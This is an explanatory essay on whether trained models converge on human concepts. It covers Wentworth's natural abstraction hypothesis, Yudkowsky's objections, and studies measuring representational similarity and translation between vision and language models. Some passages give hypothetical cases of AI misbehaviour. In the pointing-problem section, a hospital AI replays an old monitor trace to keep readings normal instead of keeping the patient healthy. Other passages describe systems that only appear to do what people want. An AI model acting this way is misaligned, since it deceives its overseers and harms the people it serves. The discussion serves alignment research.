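# Do trained models converge on human concepts? Evidence on the natural abstraction hypothesis

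## The natural abstraction hypothesis and what alignment writers build on it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide range of learning systems, including humans, learn much the same high-level concepts for describing the world. If it is true, a person and a neural network that both learn about forests will both end up with something close to the concept "tree", even though nobody built the network to think like a person. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the claim its standard form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and many of the methods alignment researchers hope to use depend on the hypothesis being true.

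Two terms recur in the debate. A network encodes each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers (a vector) called its *representation* of the input. A *latent variable* is a feature of the world that an observer infers from observations rather than observing directly. For example, a doctor infers how ill a patient is from the patient's pulse and temperature.

### The pointing problem

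Most of what people care about consists of latent variables. Wentworth's examples are trees, cars and other humans; hardly anyone has preferences about quantum states as such. Training, however, relies on measurements. Suppose a hospital wants an AI to keep a patient healthy, and its engineers reward the system whenever the bedside monitor shows a normal pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. That reward fits the goal of keeping the patient healthy and the goal of keeping the readings normal equally well. As long as the AI can do little more than adjust a drip, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so no test on the ward will tell them apart. Once it can also act on the monitor, say by replaying yesterday's trace, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and keeping the readings normal is easier than keeping the patient healthy.

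Better sensors don't solve the problem, because their output is still only a reading. Wentworth (2020) makes the general point in *Alignment By Default* that any process for collecting data on what people want is at best a proxy for what they want. Pointer-based alignment is an attempt to avoid this problem by defining the AI's goal in terms of a concept in its own model of the world. A system that predicts well how patients fare presumably has a variable somewhere in its representations for how ill the patient is. If engineers could find that variable and make it the goal, tampering with the monitor would not help the system achieve its goal, because it would not change the variable.

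The problem can arise even if such a system has all the relevant knowledge. Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of humans. The simulation predicts their behaviour and contains all the information about their values, but nobody could use it to set a goal without specifying which patterns among the molecules amount to those values. Wentworth calls this specification pointing. It is easy if the model already has a compact internal variable for the thing in question, but may be hopeless if it does not.

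### Three claims

The hypothesis combines three claims, each of which could fail while the others stood:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters to anything far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech.
- Convergence: many different kinds of learning system find and use roughly the same summaries.

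Physics supplies the best examples of abstractability. Molecules in a box of gas collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their positions and velocities grows exponentially. An observer can soon predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of particles and the volume, which the collisions don't change. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Early scientists studying a sled on a slope could have considered billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but about a dozen are enough to determine its speed.

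Let X and Y be the detailed states of two systems that are far apart, and let Λ be the summary. Abstractability requires that, approximately, P(X, Y | Λ) = P(X | Λ) · P(Y | Λ). This means that once an observer knows Λ, the remaining detail of one system gives almost no information about the other. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) adds a redundancy requirement, which is that an observer must be able to recover Λ from any one of many separate parts of the system, as one can estimate the energy of a gas from different small portions of it. Wentworth calls a summary that meets both conditions a natural latent, and it captures all the information that travels between distant systems.

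None of this shows that the summaries are human concepts, and early readers of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised that objection. Even people, with their nearly identical brains, use different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer between two islands by tracking a third, sometimes imaginary, against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding them. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, and an advanced AI might similarly have concepts that we lack. One commenter proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is one natural set of them, and pointed out that only uniqueness makes alignment much easier. Another doubted that "justice" is as natural a concept as "tree". A learner can recover a concept from the world only if the concept depends mainly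 on the thing it describes, and human ideas of justice probably depend a good deal on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

Wentworth answered that minds need not all use the same abstractions. Islanders near the equator, for example, may never form the concept of snow. Wentworth claims that the space of natural abstractions is roughly discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction has others arbitrarily close to it, so a rough indication is enough to pick one out. As evidence, Wentworth cites how easily people learn words. A listener can work out what a speaker means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if there were as many candidate meanings as possible arrangements of atoms. This is a good argument that humans share a limited stock of candidate meanings. It is weaker as an argument about machines, because humans share the design of their brains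 as well as the world they live in.

### What becomes possible if human concepts translate

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, considers what would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's ontology, the set of basic concepts it uses to model the world, the AI could not reliably represent an instruction as its user meant it. Corrigibility, or accepting correction from human overseers, would also be out of reach, unless the concept were so natural that even an alien mind would have it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, would yield rules of thumb that break down in new situations. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would have a different notion of "humans", and might replace people with something that satisfied that notion more easily. Wentworth considers a 99% probability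 of doom reasonable in such a world.

He adds that total failure is a simplification. In the more likely bad case, a translation exists but is so long that engineers would need great precision to instil it. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation, and he says the methods just listed are "back on the table". In June 2024 he gave about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist on this question, was basically right about it.

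Several readers doubted that translation would be a problem for a highly capable system, since it could work out what people mean by "company" or "accept" by predicting how they would answer questions. Wentworth replied with a toy case, an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It could predict every sound a person will make, and so hold a conversation or pass an exam, without using human concepts. Its goal would still be defined in the terms of its own model. A commenter explained how this could cause harm. While an overseer is present, the system's predictions can be checked against a real person's reactions. When it acts where nobody can check, it has to judge what a human would accept by using something inside its model, which may have matched the overseer's judgement only during training.

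Even if a network contains the right concept, something still has to make that concept its goal. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how ordinary training might do this by luck. Developers first train a network purely to predict, and it acquires a compact representation of human values. They then train it further on feedback about what people want. The feedback is flawed, but if it is noisy enough, the network may fit it more easily by using its existing representation of values than by modelling exactly how the feedback arises. The data must be accurate enough to favour values but too noisy to reveal the details of how they were collected, and Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. In 2020 he estimated a chance of about 70% that predictive training would produce a simple representation of human values and, if it did, a 10–20% chance that the rest would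 follow. The product is 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%, which he roughly halved for the long term. The failure he most expected was a system that only appears to do what people want, since people will keep whichever systems appear to do so.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes that engineers set an AI's goal by hand, a strategy he calls retargeting the search. It assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI has an internal concept for whatever its builders want to aim at, such as human values or the user's intention. It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search inside the AI, a process that accepts any goal and looks for plans to achieve it. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers would find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to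 target the concept. In a hospital's AI, for example, they would find the variable for the patient's health and connect the search to it.

The scheme is attractive because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained on one objective ends up pursuing another. Engineers would still have to solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a target worth pursuing. Wentworth concedes that the scheme does not look robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. He also suspects that engineers would have to compose the target in the AI's internal language, because it may not already exist there, and that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

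Critics in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly attacked the assumption about search. They argued that training rewards efficiency, and that efficient planners rely on shortcuts suited to a single goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, speeds up its search with rules of thumb and tables of solved endgames, all of which concern winning. An engineer who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to rebuild most of them. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal within it, as straight-line distance helps a search between any two points in a maze. He argued that engineers would need to redirect only the outermost call of the search, and the search could still generate subproblems as before. One critic granted that a trained system could have this structure but still expected real ones to be closely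 tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

Retargeting requires researchers to know what a concept looks like inside a network, and at present they do not. Wentworth distinguishes two ways of finding out. On the "mind-first" path, researchers train several networks on real-world data and look for regularities in what they represent and how. On the "territory-first" path, where he has spent most of his effort in recent years, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make one summary uniquely suited to them. The gas example illustrates why he prefers this path. Energy, particle number and volume would be equally useful to a human, an alien or a superintelligence because of how the gas particles collide, so a theorist can show that a concept is natural without first understanding any mind. Ordinary physical systems are also plentiful, which gives theorists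 many chances to check the mathematics. The theory identifies which information a summary must carry, but it offers much less on the form in which a mind would store it, which researchers would need to know for retargeting.

### Yudkowsky and reflective concepts

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In June 2024, replying to Wentworth in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expected the overlap with human concepts to vary with the kind of concept. He expects noticeable overlap on the purely predictive aspects of nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence on concepts about affordances, meaning what an agent can do with a thing, and the most on reflective concepts, whose boundaries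 depend on the mind that holds them as well as on facts about the environment.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Ease is not in the outside world, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might rate problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them and have no overall notion of difficulty. Yudkowsky allows that this particular concept may be general enough for an AI to have a matching one anyway. He thinks people find reflective concepts hard to spot because they project the concept's boundary onto the environment. The discussion partly supported this. One participant offered "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective, and another disputed "marriage", since whether a couple counts as married depends on how much weight a person gives to religious and legal criteria.

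The distinction matters because Yudkowsky also claims that corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective. If he is right, the concepts that alignment most needs to translate are the ones least likely to have a counterpart, and no amount of agreement between networks and people about apples or electrons would address his worry. In the hospital example, blood oxygen is a fact about the patient's body, while what makes a treatment worth its suffering is a much more reflective concept.

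Another commenter gave the best answer to this, arguing that human values are part of the AI's environment. They drive human behaviour, so a system that predicts people efficiently should have explicit variables for them, much as an adult watching a young cousin grow up can form an idea of what the cousin will later care about. The commenter added that such variables give no reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble human values. Neither side settled the empirical question of whether predicting people efficiently produces variables that match human values in a mind with quite different internals.

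Yudkowsky also questions whether machine learning can robustly point a system in any direction its builders choose, even if a compact mapping from the intended goal to the AI's ontology exists at training time. He guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth lies here. Wentworth thought it did not. He does not expect ordinary training to do this either, and his hopes rest on techniques such as retargeting the search. They differ over whether the AI will contain a usable concept to attach the goal to.

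### Convergence for other reasons

Networks might also agree without having found anything natural. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 May 2026, draws an analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because all three had to move fast through water. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look very different. On this view, learning systems converge when they face similar data under similar pressures, the most general of which is the pressure to compress. An apple has around 10^25 atomic degrees of freedom, but a system that treats it as a single object can often make do with its position, its momentum and a few other numbers. Limited memory favors this kind of compression in any learner. Training on the same human text and photographs brings further agreement,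 on concepts such as chairs, money and promises.

This kind of agreement can be real but fragile. Standard image classifiers recognise apples in ordinary photographs, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers across them. The resulting models were much harder to fool, and the alterations that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, an attack that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white as snow. The data already contained a human-like concept of a mountain, but a network needed the right constraint to learn it.

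The post applies this to the concept of "good" in models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, training on human data may find it, and it should survive heavy use. If it is merely convergent, it will match the human concept in most familiar cases but diverge from it under strong optimisation. A defender of natural abstractions replied that these pressures are close to universal, since every learner has to predict well and save time and memory. But the defender also guessed that "good", as humans know it, is not a natural abstraction, which gives up much of what an optimist about alignment would want. Agreement among present models cannot show which account is right, because those models share data and pressures as well as a world. The same problem applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, the claim that networks trained on different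 data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

A critique from the philosophy of physics argues that convergence, even where it is real, would not make alignment tractable. Thermodynamics is the textbook case of a higher-level theory that follows from a lower-level one, but the derivation requires choices that the molecular physics does not determine. To define the entropy of a gas, for instance, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and they choose the size of the cells. The critique also describes physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales. Neither wave optics nor ray optics alone gives a good account of caustics, the bright patterns at the boundary between the two theories. A learner with data from every scale might likewise end up with several sets of concepts that cannot be merged. Every learner also receives filtered data, since cameras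 record the wavelengths that human eyes can see and people decide what to photograph. On this view, current models agree because they have similar architectures and train on the same kinds of human-made data. An alignment plan that relies on shared concepts therefore depends on present training practice, which developers can change.

The objection about entropy is weaker than it appears, because Wentworth's argument about the gas needs little more than energy and particle number, which stay the same whatever cell size a physicist picks. The objection that models converge because they share training data is much stronger. Researchers can test it by comparing models whose training has less in common.

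Four questions are therefore open. Do separately trained models converge, and how closely? If they do, is it because of the structure of the world, or because the models share data and design? Do they converge on human concepts, including the reflective concepts that make up human values? And if a network contains a variable that matches what a doctor means by health, can engineers attach a goal to it that still holds when the system is optimising hard? Yudkowsky could accept that models converge a good deal, and even that the structure of the world is the cause, without changing his answer to either of the last two questions.

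## How similar trained models are, by measurement

Researchers compare two networks' representations by measuring how similarly they relate a set of items to one another. If both networks place a photograph of a heron nearer to one of a stork than to one of a lorry, their representations are similar in that respect. Researchers cannot compare the representations number by number, because one network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even networks of the same size usually arrange their numbers differently. Several scores summarise the similarity in a single figure, and much of the dispute over convergence comes from differences between these scores.

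### Three similarity scores

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (the neighbour score, for short) counts shared neighbours. Let N_A(i) be the k items that model A places closest to item i, and N_B(i) the k items that model B places closest to it. For n items,

score = (1/n) · Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the sum runs over all the items and the bars stand for the number of items in a set. Suppose k is 2 and the item is the heron. Model A's two closest items are the stork and a gull, and model B's are the stork and a fishing boat. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the heron contributes 0.5, and the final score is the average over all items. Two unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) by chance. The score takes no account of the order of the neighbours, their distances, or anything outside the k closest.

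To compare two models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), researchers build a table for each model of the similarities between all pairs of items, then subtract the averages. They then compute how closely the two tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the score. The broadest contrasts in the data, such as animals versus vehicles, dominate CKA, so it can be high for two models that disagree about details.

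Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also uses every pair of items. Researchers list the distances between all pairs in each model and correlate the two lists, usually by rank. Ranking discards the sizes of the distances, and every pair counts equally. A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, and most of them join items that are barely related.

### The original experiments

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scene pictures, through 78 vision models and computed neighbour scores with k = 10. They also tested every model on 19 image-classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best result. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied much more. The 78 included one untrained network and dozens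 of small ones, many of which had learned from computer-generated images. The competent models probably had more ordinary photographs in their training data, which may also explain some of their similarity.

The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then checked whether each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The match was closer for language models that were better at predicting text and for larger vision models. It was closest for CLIP, a family of vision models, which is unsurprising because CLIP learns from images paired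 with text.

The highest scores were about 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but it amounts to fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left it open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models. They also pointed out that images and text carry different information, since a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a caption can't convey everything about a solar eclipse. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

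The choice of score affected the result. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred the neighbour score because CKA also requires models to agree on how similar unrelated items are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and the exact similarity may not be important. In a hybrid of the two scores, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

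### Correcting for size

A larger model can score higher on some similarity measures without having learned anything in common with the model it is compared to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, the length d of a model's vectors. Even when two representations of the same n items are unrelated, any feature of one will correlate slightly with any feature of the other by chance. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones do not cancel, and longer vectors add more of them. The resulting baseline grows roughly as d/n, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the Wikipedia experiment. Gröger and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model with a fixed number of items, that raw CKA tends to 1 as the vectors lengthen, however weak the true relation is. The neighbour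 score does not have this problem, since its chance level depends only on k and n.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates similarity scores, and more so for deeper models, because they have more pairs that could match by chance. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one involves 384 pairs. This bias affects any score that researchers report as a maximum.

Calibration corrects for both effects. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random one, repeated the whole search over layers, and recorded the best score. They did this many times to estimate the scores that unrelated data would produce. If s is the raw score and τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, with τ at 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1.

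They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia items and the original model families. The correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 under Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation fits the other after rotation. It stayed near 0.85 under the neighbour score. Even where the models agreed on which items were nearby, they did not agree on the distances to those items. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships, a claim they named the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, because models that matched in full would also share neighbours.

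A correlation of 0.85 means that agreement rises steadily with capability, but it does not measure the level of agreement. Calibration also does not make a low neighbour score high.

### Larger sets of items

With only 1,024 items to choose from, a model's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items as queries but searched for each model's neighbours among up to 15 million image–caption pairs. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, with the language model OpenLLaMA. The pair's score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Many of the remaining matches in the large sets were near-duplicate images that the researchers' filter had missed.

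Koepke and colleagues illustrate the cause with a car. In a small set, the closest match for both models may be the only other car available. In a large set, the closest match can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model, so the matches differ even though both are sensible.

A larger set does not always lower the score this much. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew. This comparison somewhat favors them, because two vision models receive the same pixels, whereas a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write new captions of about 500 words for a million images. The longer captions raised scores overall, but scores still fell as the set grew, so a lack of detail in the captions explains only part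 of the drop.

Agreement between models held steady as the set grew if k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, stayed at 1% of the set. In a set of 15 million items, k is then 150,000, and a group of neighbours that large is about as specific as a broad category. With a million items and k = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 more than weaker ones did, but they still agreed more when k was 1% of the set.

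When Koepke and colleagues added up to a dozen images for each caption, the neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely changed. The score fell because the vision model's lists of nearest neighbours filled up with other images for the same caption. The researchers treat the drop as a defect of the measure, since a real collection of images and text contains many valid matches for each item.

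To check whether the original trend had continued, they fitted a line relating capability to agreement with DINOv2 in the 19 language models from the 2024 study, then used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones. An R² of 1 would mean the predictions were perfect, and a negative R² means that guessing the newer models' average would have done better. R² was 0.30 when they measured capability by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.49 when they measured it by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, because the newer models improved on the tests without agreeing more with DINOv2. When they measured agreement with calibrated CKA or RSA, the prediction failed for all six measures of capability. They used the same vision models throughout, which may have limited the agreement, although the plateau appeared with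 all four sizes of DINOv2. The newest language models in the test date from 2025, so the strongest current systems might behave differently.

To see what the two kinds of model do share, Koepke and colleagues turned to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, again with long captions. They expressed the agreement between vision and language models as a share of the agreement between vision models:

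| Measure | What it compares | Share of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Mostly the broadest contrasts | 83–92% |
| RSA, all items | The full ranking of distances | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each class | The ranking among items of one class | 77–85% |

Koepke and colleagues then kept only the few directions along which each model's vectors vary most. RSA between a vision model and a language model peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. The extra directions carry real information, because models of the same kind agree about them. They conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. The within-class figure fits this conclusion less well than the others. If the models differed in the fine detail, vision-language agreement within a class should be especially poor, yet it comes closer to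 the level among vision models than agreement on the full ranking does.

### Shared relations and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects to the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis. The neighbour score is local and compares which items are related, while CKA is global and compares how strongly they are related. When only one of them survives calibration, either difference could be the reason.

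To separate the two, they built a global score that disregards distances. For each model, they joined all the items into a minimum spanning tree, which is the network with no loops and the shortest possible total length of links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 of the original model pairs scored significantly above chance, and the tree score rose with capability much as the neighbour score did. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

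You et al. next made the scores also depend on how closely distances match between the models. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are its rescaled lengths in the two models. The constant τ, unrelated to the threshold in calibration, sets the tolerance for differences in length. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is about 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings, and the tree score fell almost identically.

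Some decline in agreement was inevitable, since few separately trained models could match as precisely as the strictest settings require. The more informative finding is that agreement also rose less with capability as the requirement tightened. More capable models agree better about which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on how far apart the items are.

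The claim about global structure is weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language comparisons, these links make up about 88% of the links the trees share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score at k = 1, which would explain why the two correlate so closely. The trees share more of the remaining links than chance would produce, but nobody has shown that this number grows with model size.

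### Whether ten neighbours in a thousand are local

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the neighbour score that survived calibration measures local agreement. Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours among 1,024 items local, and You and colleagues use the same setting for their local measure. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten is about 1% of the set, and that at this proportion agreement stayed stable and the capability trend persisted in their own tests. They interpret the supposedly local agreement as agreement about broad categories.

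Their measurements support them. When the set grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour in OpenLLaMA rose from 0.50 to 0.76, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For images in DINOv2 it rose from 0.80 to 0.91. The original neighbours were the closest in the small set, but the larger set contained much closer ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves the related point that enlarging the set while keeping the number of neighbours (k) fixed shrinks each neighbourhood, so the fall in the score is at least partly an effect of scale. This is compatible with the findings of Koepke and colleagues, who also treat the larger set as a finer test and add that models of the same kind score far higher on it than a vision model and a language model do.

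Vision and language models can share a good deal of global structure without sharing more of it as they grow. This explains much of the apparent conflict between Gröger and colleagues, who find little evidence of convergence in CKA, and Koepke and colleagues, who report high calibrated CKA on ImageNet. The captions also affect the scores. On the original 1,024 images, calibrated CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as Koepke and colleagues lengthened the new captions, and it was lower with the short Wikipedia captions that Gröger and colleagues used.

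Studies of other kinds of model have not found a general rule. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with state-space models, a rival design, and its findings closely match the Aristotelian hypothesis. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) studies models trained on EEG, electrical recordings from the scalp. Within a family of these models, the neighbour score rose with model size but CKA did not. Between EEG models and language models, however, CKA rose with capability while the neighbour score showed no consistent trend.

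None of the three critiques overturns the finding that vision and language models agree well above chance on which things broadly belong together. The claim that agreement increases with capability is less secure, because it rests mainly on coarse measures and on models from 2024 or earlier. Exact distances and the closest neighbours in a large collection match well only when the models work with the same kind of data.

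The coarse agreement is more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because two minds can share a broad category like "car" while disagreeing about which two cars are most alike. But these scores compare arrangements of items, so a high score does not show that either network has a separate variable for "car" that an engineer could find. Models that agree broadly might also disagree about borderline cases. Two models might both separate healthy patients from very ill ones but differ over a patient kept stable by sedation, and an AI with the goal of keeping patients healthy could exploit such a case.

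Low scores are equally inconclusive, because two models may hold the same information but arrange it differently. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) tested this on images of the same astronomical objects from two surveys. As models grew, their raw agreement on which objects were neighbours improved less than their agreement after the researchers fitted a linear map from one representation to the other.

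## Translation between models, and what causes the agreement

Two models can arrange the same items in similar ways even though neither could use the other's representations. A network's later layers respond to particular directions in the vectors they receive, and a similarity score does not show whether a vector from another model would produce the right response. Researchers therefore test this by moving representations from one model into another. In model stitching, the oldest version of this test, they join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which this worked for vision models trained on different photograph collections. However, a connecting layer trained on the task may perform part of the task itself, so recent tests restrict what the connection can learn.

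### Translating text without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model to another. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search systems use these vectors to compare passages. The researchers gave their translator up to a million vectors from each of two models, but no passage was represented in both sets, so the translator had to rely on the overall shape of the two clouds of vectors.

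Small networks convert each model's vectors into a common space and back out. During training, a separate network learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator improves until the two are hard to distinguish. A vector translated into the other model's space and back must also return to where it started, and vectors that were close together must stay close after translation. When Jha and colleagues dropped either of these requirements, accuracy fell to zero.

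The accuracy test compared each translated vector with 8,192 real vectors from the target model. When the two models were built on different base networks, the nearest real vector came from the same passage as the translated one 82–100% of the time. The cosine similarity between the translation and the correct vector was 0.74–0.87 for these pairs. The highest similarity, 0.92, came from two models both built on BERT, whose vectors could be matched perfectly even without translation. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to matching accuracy here, since a rival method reached 0.85 on one pair but almost never found the right passage.

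The translators were trained on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and they did worse on unfamiliar material. When translating between models with different base networks, their accuracy was 53–100% on tweets but only 1–60% on hospital records. Accuracy to and from the image–text model CLIP ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. The shared shape is enough to determine a translation for ordinary prose, but it is much less reliable for specialised text.

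### Swapping France for Germany

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model could use another's representation in the middle of a task. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the first model, the recipient, answers "Berlin". The researchers recorded the hidden state of a second model, the donor, at the word "France", meaning the vector that one of its layers computes there. They converted this vector and put it in place of the recipient's hidden state at "Germany". The recipient then answered "Paris".

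In language models, the early and middle layers build a kind of key at the subject of the sentence, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer from the network's weights. The donor supplies only the key, so the recipient has to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights.

The conversion is

ẑ_B = μ_B + s · R(z_A − μ_A),

where z_A is the donor's hidden state, μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states of the donor and recipient, R is a rotation and s is a single number. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, with the donor's average at (1, 1) and its "France" at (3, 1). Centring gives (2, 0). If R is a quarter turn, the result is (0, 2), and scaling by 1.5 gives (0, 3). If the recipient's average is (4, 2), the converted vector is (4, 5). Cheng and colleagues calculate R directly from hidden states for the same subjects in both models, choosing the rotation that brings the two sets closest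 together. The scale s is the ratio of their overall spreads. A rotation cannot stretch or bend anything, so it can succeed only if the two models already arrange their keys in much the same shape.

The study covered 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It tested 20 pairs of models on 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. The researchers fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts and tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. In the median pair, 41% of swaps produced the donor's answer. Swapping in the recipient's own state for "France" worked only 55% of the time, so the converted state did about three-quarters as well as the recipient's own. Random and shuffled rotations succeeded at most 2.2% of the time.

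More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and skew the space, did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and significantly worse in 11. Translating from one model to another through a third kept 99% of the direct route's accuracy. A rotation restricted to 256 directions per model kept 74% of the full rotation's accuracy, which suggests that most of the usable agreement lies in a fairly small part of the space.

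The experiment covers only factual recall, and its main test uses only facts that both models recall, so it cannot show how much their knowledge differs. Fitting the map also requires paired facts, which the translator of Jha and colleagues does not need. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour in a chosen way, provide some evidence beyond facts. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, found that simple linear maps can transfer these vectors from one language model to another, where the vectors still control behaviour.

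### From text to images

All these transfers are between models that learned from text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also tried moving concepts between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's hidden states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The same calculation on an image classifier gives a direction for each category, such as "elephant". They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, using 23 language models and 19 classifiers.

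Adding a language model's rotated vector to a classifier's hidden states raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold on average, and the average effect was positive for all 437 pairs of models. But on a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and transfer in the other direction reached 20%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The rotation mostly carried over broad categories, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share a coarse layout.

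The classifiers had not seen text, but they had learned from photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Vision models that learned without such labels did not show this kind of agreement, although their representations resembled those of language models in other respects. People may therefore have supplied part of the structure that made the transfer possible.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, Andrew Trask (2026) drew much larger conclusions from *Plato's Key*. He wrote that networks are converging on "the same neurons", and that 99.99% of training extracts what developers already have. On this view, interpretability is probably solvable, and the worst risks of self-improving AI systems are smaller than many fear, because such systems would eventually run out of new concepts.

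The measurements don't support these claims. If the models had the same neurons, renumbering them would be enough to translate between models, but the translation used a rotation, which mixes many coordinates of the donor's vector into each coordinate of the recipient's. The success rate was 41%, and the test was restricted to facts that both models recall, so it cannot show that they contain little else. Trask also says that training on images gives the same neurons, but Cheng and colleagues tested only language models, and Murphy and Brostow found much weaker transfer between text and image classifiers. A finite stock of concepts also wouldn't limit how well a system could use them.

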